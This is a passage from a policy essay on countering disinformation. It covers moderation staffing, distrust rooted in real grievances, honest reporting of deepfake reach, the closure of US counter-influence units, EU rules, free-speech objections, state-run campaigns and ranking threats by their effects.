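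Companies need investigators who look for accounts with a common owner, as well as reviewers who know the local language. In Myanmar, a reviewer who saw a page about a pop star had no way of knowing that soldiers ran it. Because small countries bring in little advertising money, companies will be tempted to use AI translation instead of people. That may work well for common languages, but somebody should test it on local slang and slurs before companies rely on it.

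Human rights groups worry that governments will use moderation against their critics. Myanmar's authorities would have liked Facebook to remove Rohingya accounts of the killings. Police can also threaten or arrest a company's local staff. Companies may therefore have to employ reviewers abroad and publish the removal requests they get from governments.

### Repairing the grievances

The AIDS story was believable partly because the US Public Health Service really had left black men with syphilis untreated. In *From Panic to Policy*, Wilde argues that governments should spend less effort countering foreign propaganda and more addressing the reasons people distrust their government. He cites a survey in 22 democracies that linked trust to whether people had a say in policy, whether officials responded to their concerns and how corrupt the government seemed.

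In Springfield, for example, the arrival of thousands of Haitians had put pressure on clinics and roads. Ohio's governor sent state police to help with traffic and $2.5 million for health care in the same week that Trump repeated the rumour about cats. An earlier response might have left residents less angry and less receptive to the rumour.

These measures are worth taking for their own sake, but they are a slow and uncertain defence against disinformation. Bill Clinton apologised for the Tuskegee study in 1997, but many respondents to Bogart and Thorburn's survey eight years later still believed that HIV was man-made. Some grievances also have no fair remedy. Trump's supporters were angry in 2020 because their candidate had lost, and no government could have remedied that without cheating the majority.

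### Reporting reach honestly

Even careful research on reach can produce alarming numbers. The deepfakes in the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues averaged 8 million views, but the median was 160,000, because a few posts were enormously popular. An official who wants a bigger budget has a reason to quote the average. The median is a better guide to a typical deepfake in the sample, though the sample came from the platforms' own recommendations, which probably favoured popular posts.

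Governments and companies should report the median, the share of all content that people saw, and whatever they know about belief or behaviour. If they know nothing about belief or behaviour, they should say so. Small numbers could make everyone complacent, as the FBI was about the first intrusion into the Democrats' network in 2015. Officials can avoid this by investigating an operation as a crime even when it has few readers.

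### Closures in Washington, new powers in Brussels

The United States has dismantled much of its capacity to do this work. In December 2024 Congress let the authority of the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire, and in April 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, closed the smaller office that replaced it. The new attorney general, Pam Bondi, had ordered the closure of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. The federal cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave and stopped funding a centre through which states shared information about threats to elections. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced plans to fold the Foreign Malign Influence Center into other parts of her office.

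The Active Measures Working Group exposed foreign campaigns in the 1980s with no budget, so a government doesn't need large organisations to do this. But the group relied on evidence from the FBI and diplomats abroad, and agencies that no longer have anyone looking for such campaigns will have less evidence to send.

The EU has taken the opposite approach. Since July 2025 it has used its previously voluntary code of practice on disinformation as a benchmark for whether platforms that signed it are complying with the Digital Services Act. In November 2025 the European Commission announced a "Democracy Shield", including a centre where member governments can share information about foreign manipulation. The next month it fined X €120 million, partly for how the platform sold blue check marks, which had helped the fake Bloomberg account spread the picture of an explosion at the Pentagon.

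Since October 2025, EU rules have also required political advertisements to name their sponsors. The older cases support sponsor disclosure more strongly than AI labels, because disclosure lets people see who is speaking. But Meta and Google responded by refusing to carry political advertising in the EU, which hurts new parties that have few other ways to reach voters.

### The free-speech case against government units

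The people who closed the American units accused them of censorship, and some of their examples are good. In October 2020 the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Twitter blocked links to the story. Fifty-one former intelligence officials wrote that the story had "the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", though they admitted they had no evidence that Russia was involved. The laptop was real, and newspapers later verified many of the emails. The FBI had been warning platforms to expect a hack-and-leak operation, although it had held the laptop since 2019.

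Facebook also removed claims that people had made the virus behind COVID-19, then stopped in May 2021 when scientists and officials began to take the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. Nobody had proved or disproved the claim. A platform that fears regulation may treat an official's polite request as an order, and users whose posts are removed never learn who made the request.

Two states and several social media users sued over such requests. Lower courts found that some officials had probably gone beyond persuading platforms and coerced them. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the government was responsible for the removals they complained about. It did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

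These arguments are strong against officials who ask platforms to remove what citizens say, but much weaker against officials who publish evidence that a foreign government is behind a network of fake accounts. A government unit could limit itself to publishing such evidence and disclose all its contacts with platforms. Foreign and domestic speech will sometimes be hard to tell apart, because foreign operators copy domestic arguments and citizens repeat foreign stories. When in doubt, the unit should describe the fake accounts and leave the opinions alone.

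### When a government is the source

A harder problem is that governments and leading politicians were behind several of the worst campaigns. Rwanda's ruling party effectively had its own radio station, and Myanmar's army ran the fake celebrity pages. Presidents and prime ministers made the claims about Iraq's weapons to the public, and Trump himself claimed that he had won the 2020 election. A government unit set up to counter disinformation is unlikely to expose its own leader, and the leader could use it against opponents who tell the truth.

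Democracies also run covert campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to make people in the Philippines distrust a Chinese vaccine. As in the AIDS story, a government put strangers' health at risk to embarrass a rival. Nobody has measured how many people refused the vaccine as a result. Still, a government that does this has little standing to condemn other governments for it. It could start by forbidding its agencies to spread false health claims.

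The best protection against a leader's lies comes from institutions the leader doesn't control. Judges rejected the stolen-election claim, Georgia's officials recounted the ballots, and a jury awarded damages to the two Atlanta election workers the lies had hurt. UN inspectors exposed the Niger papers. They couldn't stop the war, but their work let the public see afterwards who had been careless. Governments that want to protect the public from disinformation should preserve the independence of courts, election officials and statistics agencies, even though doing so mostly limits their own power.

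In Rwanda in 1994, no such institution was left to appeal to. American officials considered jamming RTLM, but Pentagon lawyers and planners objected that it would be expensive, legally doubtful and not very effective. Evidence from places where hills blocked the station's signal suggests that silencing it early might have prevented some of the killing, though the new government could have moved the broadcasts to Radio Rwanda. Jamming foreign stations is a dangerous power, and it makes sense only against broadcasts that direct people to kill.

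### Ranking threats by their effects

No government can respond to every falsehood, so officials need a way to set priorities. They could start with the falsehoods for which they have credible evidence of the highest level of effect.

| Highest level of effect | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Doppelganger | Remove the fake accounts, investigate the sponsor, give honest figures |
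| Belief | The pope's jacket | Label or correct it, and make no law because of it |
| Behaviour | Springfield's pets | Protect the people at risk and have local officials deny the story at once |
| Institutional outcome | Iraq's weapons | Delay the decision until someone independent has checked the claim |

The size of the effect matters as well. The fake Pentagon picture, which was followed by a brief dip in share prices, shouldn't rank above a false claim about vaccines that thousands of parents believe and may soon act on.

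If officials ranked false stories only by their past effects, they would also have to wait for damage before acting. So they should ask whether a story that has done nothing yet is about to reach people through someone they trust, just before a decision it could influence. In late 2023 the false story about Zelensky's yachts had little measurable effect, but members of Congress were repeating it while they decided on aid to Ukraine. It therefore deserved a quick, public answer, unlike a fake picture of a pope's coat with a hundred times as many views.

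When officials assess a fake's impact, they should not count effects that come only from their own alarm, such as the ban on AI voices in robocalls that followed the New Hampshire call. Otherwise, any overreaction would seem to be evidence that the reaction was needed.
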